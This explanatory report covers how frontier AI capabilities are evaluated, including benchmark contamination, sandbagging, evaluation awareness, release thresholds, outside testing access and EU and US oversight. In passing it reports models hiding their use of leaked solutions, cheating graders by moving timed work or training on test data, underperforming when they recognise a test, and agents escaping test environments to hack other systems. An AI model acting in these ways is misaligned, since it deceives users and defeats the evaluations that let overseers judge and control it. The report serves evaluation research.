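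More computation usually helps too. AISI thought Mythos 5 would probably have done better in its simulated attacks with a higher token limit. But a score can fall when a model reasons for longer. FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 63.6%, with its reasoning length set to medium. At higher settings it passed more of the checks for correct code, but it also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, and its overall score dropped.

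A company that wants code it can accept without editing should use the medium setting, but someone estimating how well the model can program should look at the correctness checks on the highest setting.

What a model can do also depends on who is using it. In Anthropic's chemistry trials, people got more out of Mythos 5 the more they knew about chemistry and the more skilfully they prompted it. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs who had the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of trial an uplift study, because it measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. This trial can give only a rough estimate, because its comparison group had just three people.

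### Why a result is only a lower bound

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tells staff to treat any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and other elicitation methods keep improving. People can apply next year's methods to a model tested this year and get more out of it without changing its weights.

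A finding that a model can't do a task may not hold for long. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. By June, AISI reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 that Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's statement there doesn't explain the change, which could have come from a later version of the model or from better test conditions. Either way, a company that had taken the April result as proof of safety would have been wrong within two months.

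Sometimes the tests are too easy to show a model's limit. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on its abilities, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and on some information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on a test in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model, along with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Such a judgement can be well founded, but it depends partly on what the developer chooses to tell the tester.

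Testers also find the limits of only the abilities they look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers. Most scored close to zero on commitments to search for risks nobody had identified yet.

### Scores that are too high

A success sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the task rather than recalled the answer. Benchmark questions often leak into training data, word for word or closely paraphrased. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by its own reasoning, but has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions, chosen at random. Its score will be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%, and the extra four points may be more than the gap between two leading models.

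Answers can also leak into the test environment. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases in a small sample, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. Anthropic ran this test to measure honesty, but a capability benchmark with similar leaks would count copied solutions as evidence of programming skill if its grader checked only whether the code worked.

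Training on similar tasks is harder to correct for, because it isn't cheating. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tasks precise enough to mark automatically can also be used for training, and that some platforms for running benchmarks are also used for reinforcement learning. A model can therefore improve more on tasks with a clear pass mark than on work without one. Scoring rules can also reward behaviour that users don't want. On a multiple-choice medical test, a model gains marks by guessing when it is unsure, but a doctor would rather it said so.

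For a developer deciding on safeguards, a score that is too high is less of a problem than one that is too low. An inflated score may lead the developer to block harmless requests, which hurts users, but it won't cause the developer to miss a dangerous ability. Inflated scores are a more serious problem when comparing models, because leaked test answers may help one model and not another.

### Scores that are too low

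Refusals lower scores, and so do technical limits. Results on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench depended heavily on time limits and computer memory, so version 4.0 allows more time and gives some tasks more memory. Overly narrow grading can lower scores too. DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, often uses hidden tests written for one solution. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes failed these tests with code that was as valid as the expected solution or more careful, such as code that checked its inputs.

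Anthropic found that earlier runs of the training speed test had used whatever processor was free. When it repeated the test on one type of processor, Opus 4.7's average rose from 35 to 51, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 16 and 17. The published results had greatly understated the gap between the two models.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. They can also fine-tune the model on good answers and see whether its score jumps. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another AI model read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from biology tests and 300 from hacking tests. It found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

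By the same calculation as for the 30 failures, finding no sandbagging in 500 of these transcripts puts the upper limit on its rate at about 0.6%, and finding none in 300 puts it at about 1%. But these limits cover only sandbagging that the reader could recognise. If a model deliberately gave a slightly worse answer and its reasoning gave no hint why, the reader would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

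### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a recent figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The corresponding figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which AI investigators put the model into invented situations to see whether it misbehaves. Another AI investigator then reviews each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, which means that the readings connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure therefore isn't a count of how often the model said it was being tested. It also comes from tests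 of behaviour, so it can't be applied directly to tests of capability.

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affected a choice but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a fair complaint, because the effect can go both ways. Among the cases that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes recognised a test and behaved well. In others it internally treated the situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Without knowing which is more common, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

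Researchers can measure how test awareness affects a model's results. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of several open-weight models, identified internal activity associated with test awareness. The researchers then strengthened or weakened that activity and observed how the results changed. Microsoft's summary, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model, so a correction for one model may be wrong for another. Anthropic had used a similar technique on Mythos 5 in June. Partly on that evidence, it thought test awareness was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions about that model's behaviour.

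Capability tests can have the same problem. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's tests of Meta's model Muse Spark, which named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and underperformed in some tests. Awareness can lower a capability score this way, but it can't make a model write a working exploit if it lacks the skill. If a score is unexpectedly low, testers should therefore repeat the test in a more realistic setting, or with the internal signs of awareness suppressed, before recording it as the baseline.

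## How findings about capability lead to a release decision

In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a multiple-choice test of virology questions with images, about twice the human experts' average of 0.221. The score didn't by itself tell Anthropic whether to release the model. Anthropic turned results like this into a decision in several steps:

1. It ran the test on several saved versions of the model, including one without harmlessness safeguards, and kept the highest score.
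2. It compared that score with the level it treats as notable, which for this test is the experts' average.
3. Its specialists combined the result with those of other biology tests and wrote an analysis, and colleagues commented on it.
4. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided what the analysis meant for the thresholds in its safety policy.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 might give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. It still released the model to everyone, but with real-time filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the weights. The virology score helped determine these safeguards.

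### Three assessments, from cheap to expensive

Human trials cost too much to run on every model, so developers usually start with something cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for particular skills that experts think an attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique. For a model near a threshold, it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
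- A threat simulation assessment reproduces a large part of an attack under safe conditions. Novices might carry out harmless versions of the main laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without.

A developer can stop as soon as one kind of assessment gives good enough evidence that the risk is low. If the new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, the developer looks for a bottleneck that the model can't remove. If there is none, the developer simulates the threat. The Forum adds that in practice the process is often less orderly, with several kinds of assessment running at once.

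The bottleneck argument works only if the remaining obstacle really stops people. Suppose an attack has three difficult steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each one, so the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance to 90% on two steps but doesn't help with the third, the bottleneck remains, but the novice's overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The Forum also points out that an attacker can combine models. One might supply the ideas and another the practical details, though neither can complete the assessment's tasks alone.

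With a simulation, evaluators don't have to guess which step matters, but the results can still be wrong. They can overstate the risk because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. A trial with few participants can also miss a real effect. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them only from time to time, to judge the risk from AI models in general, and then applying the results to similar models.

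### Does general ability track dangerous ability?

A relative assessment often relies on general benchmarks, so it assumes that a model with less general ability is also less capable of dangerous tasks. One way to check this assumption is to look at Anthropic's virology scores.

| Model | Virology score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 |
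| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 |

The two Mythos models are the most capable in general and also have the highest virology scores, which fits the assumption. But scores did not rise steadily across the three Opus models, from oldest to newest, and Mythos 5 scored no higher than Mythos Preview. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

Other biology tests contain clearer exceptions. Sonnet 5 mostly did better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, although Anthropic ranks it below the Opus models overall. Sonnet 5 was also worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse than two older models on a test of evading the checks companies make before synthesising DNA.

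The assumption therefore seems reasonable when one model is far more capable than the other, but it can't settle a comparison between models of similar capability. It also fails for models with unusual training. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences could be dangerous despite poor general scores, so the Forum excludes such models from the rule that exempts small models from the assessment.

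Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase in capability. A developer may accept a model that is slightly stronger than the last safe one, then another that is slightly stronger than that. After several releases, the newest model may be far more capable than the only one that anyone tested thoroughly. Developers can prevent this by deciding in advance how large an increase in capability, or how much time since the last full assessment, will require a new one.

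### A policy that starts with general benchmarks

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. It leaves blanks for the numbers. A developer that adopts it treats a model as safe, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a general capability threshold on every listed benchmark of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
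- It scores below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer has to start more intensive tests for the dangerous abilities themselves. For biology, the draft gives reference scores on two tests of laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% on one and 38% on the other, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57% and 20%. If a developer sets the limits at 45% and 15%, a model that scores 40% and 16% has to take the fuller tests because it exceeds the second limit by one point. METR intends the limits to be low because a missed warning could do much more harm than the extra testing caused by a false alarm.

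In the fuller tests, the developer looks for a task that anyone with the dangerous ability could do and tries to show that the model can't do it. The developer has to try hard to make the model succeed, using fine-tuning, tools and the best scaffold it can build. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which abilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the developer has to add the required protections or stop development and release until it does.

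The developer repeats this process every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective training compute of the last one it tested fully. If each new model uses twice the compute of the one before, the second release after a full test reaches that threshold. Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor could let small increases add up without a full test.

The draft's example of a general threshold is the capability of the best models of early 2024, so any leading model today would exceed it. METR warns that the second stage may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. The draft is more useful to a smaller company, which can avoid expensive trials while its models are weak and knows in advance at what point it will need them.

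### Thresholds at three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds mostly in words. The table uses Anthropic's thresholds from mid-2026, OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make known weapons. CB-2: a substitute for scarce experts in making new ones | High: help that enables people with basic training to make known threats. Critical: enables an expert to make a highly dangerous new one | Enough help for attackers with low to medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
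| Hacking | Not among the policy's four threat models | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Progress at twice the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially faster progress than in the past, or full automation of a research team at similar cost |

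OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical. All three companies consider similar dangers, but a model could cross a threshold at one company and not at another. For example, a model that made researchers much more productive without doubling the pace of progress might reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have formal thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic assesses it separately from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking skills, and states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

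Thresholds also change. In April 2026, a model reached the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as teams with expert support and moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this definition because they make people more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, it defined CB-2 as the ability to replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the thresholds for new weapons and for AI research among the recent changes to its policy.

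The new wording for weapons is clearer, and Anthropic pointed out the problem before making the change. But a company isn't firmly bound by a threshold if it can rewrite it when its models get close.

### Claude Sonnet 5: cleared by comparison

A developer can do less testing when it assesses a new model relative to others. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared the model with two stronger ones on automated tasks from AI research. It ran no new staff survey and calculated no score for Sonnet 5 on its overall capability index.

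| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 372 times | 431 times | 285 times |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 51 times | 70 times | 26 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 24.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 70% | 85% | 76% |

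Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on all five tasks and worse than Opus 4.7 on four. The best models had long since passed most of the levels Anthropic set for these tasks, but the tasks could still distinguish a weaker model from them. Sonnet 5 didn't reach the level that counts as 40 hours of human work on either the chip program or the forecast.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 didn't cross the threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already decided didn't cross it. This reasoning depends on the earlier decision being right, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's July models, which included Mythos 5, had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR was right, being weaker than Mythos 5 doesn't show that a model is below the threshold. Sonnet 5's own results would still make it unlikely to have crossed the threshold,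 but Anthropic would need to argue from those results directly.

In biology, the argument was weaker because Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 to be about as capable as Opus 4.8, rather than clearly less capable. Anthropic repeated its conclusion about Opus 4.8 and ran automated tests but no trials involving people. Sonnet 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at predicting how RNA sequences will behave, and it passed the level that Anthropic treats as notable on the virus-shell test. Anthropic regards success on these tests as necessary for designing new biological agents but far from sufficient, so these results didn't put the model over CB-2.

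### Claude Mythos 5.2: faster work, poor plans

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 more thoroughly by having teams use it to write plans for two biology scenarios. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

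But no report from this or any earlier trial scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially related to the problem and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2.

The two measures support different conclusions. Producing a plan in two days instead of 15 doesn't make it workable. The feasibility score is more relevant to this threshold because CB-2 is about replacing a leading specialist, whose main value is knowing which plans will work.

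But the time saved matters too, because a team that works faster can try more ideas and has more time to correct its mistakes. A serious group would also spend much more than sixteen hours, and the teams reported problems with the product and its tools, so the trial may have understated what the model could do. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts the method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes these weaknesses.

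### Claude Mythos Preview: when the tests run out

Mythos Preview passed nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks. On one task, speeding up a language model's training, it averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a fourfold speedup counts as four to eight hours of human work. These results did not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, because a model that passes the tasks may still lack other skills that researchers need.

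The model also found two new ways to cheat. In some training runs it moved the work outside the part of the program the test timed, and in some forecasting runs it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs that failed its checks, and people reviewed every run that produced a top score.

Anthropic then asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 were a random sample, one in 18 is compatible with up to about 27% of all staff thinking the model could already do this. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so.

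The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement that the model was below the threshold, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

### What number would change the decision?

Mowshowitz argues that such decisions are ultimately based on "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and then decides whether the model feels as if it has crossed a threshold. He thinks the results are usually good. But he wants to know how much higher the number in the biology trial would have had to be to change the decision on Mythos 5.2, and he disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for AI research.

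Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview gives one reason a numerical limit can mislead. Only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer can be scored, and the model was already very strong on those. It was still weak at things like choosing a sensible project or noticing that a result is wrong. Under a numerical limit based on the available tests, the model would have counted as able to replace researchers, although the people working with it could see that it couldn't.

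Anthropic has also set numerical thresholds for some individual tests. In one, experts rated Mythos Preview's help with biological weapons from 0 to 4. Anthropic said, either beforehand or when it reported the results, that a 4 from at least a third of the experts would be a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. None of them gave a 4, and the median rating was 2.

It isn't clear whether the developer set the limit before or after seeing the results. The timing matters because a developer who has seen the results can easily choose a limit that the model stays below. Developers can record their methods and scoring rules before testing, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that they often discover flaws in a test only while running it.

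METR's draft policy offers a compromise. A developer would publish one set of scores below which it is confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and another set that it would expect from a model that has the ability. Scores in between would require judgement. Anthropic could do this for its biology trial, which produces comparable figures for successive models. For example, it might announce that any report scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility would require a new review by outside experts. The criticism is therefore stronger for biology than for AI research, where the company has few unsaturated tests to base a number on.

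### Changing what the model learns

When a model has a dangerous ability, a developer can restrict who uses it. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, which organisations can get only by applying through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control access this way, so it has to change the model itself.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

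The filtering roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the hacking test, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Because the model's weights are public, anyone can also try to train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering makes misuse somewhat harder, but if the test is a good guide to real attacks, a model that still passes 81% of it needs other precautions.

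### What outside testers can see

Developers make these decisions about their own products, so outside testing is an important check. How much it can establish depends on access:

- With prompts and answers alone, a tester can show that a model has an ability but can't easily tell whether a failure is genuine.
- With the model's written reasoning, a version without safeguards and the developer's own results, a tester can rule out some refusals and deliberate underperformance.
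- With access to the weights and internal activity, often called white-box access, a tester can also fine-tune the model and look for signs that it recognises the test.

METR (2026) had some of the second kind of access to Mythos 5.1. For 10 business days it could run the model and read its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with its own tests, so an error or omission by Anthropic could have affected METR's conclusions.

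METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) looked at whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but didn't try to verify that the company had complied with any particular threshold. METR's name in a system card doesn't necessarily mean that METR endorsed the release decision.

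Other researchers think such access is too limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time, which makes their results less rigorous. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion about METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research (2026) wants white-box access in particular, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until it is released.

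Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access, since weights can be stolen and research details can help competitors. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September key AI companies had nevertheless committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. As the title suggests, evaluators still have to turn that access into useful results.

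### Government testing in the US and the EU

In the US, government testing is voluntary for developers. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a way to test the hacking abilities of advanced American models before their wider release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by early August and was discussing the next steps. The tests cover only cybersecurity, so they wouldn't detect a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

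The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's rules are less precise about how much access outside testers should get. Its code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term. A developer could argue that 10 days of prompts and answers is enough, while an evaluator could argue that testers need the model's weights.

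The extent of the Commission's powers before release is also uncertain. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous model on the market but would have less power over developers' tests before release.
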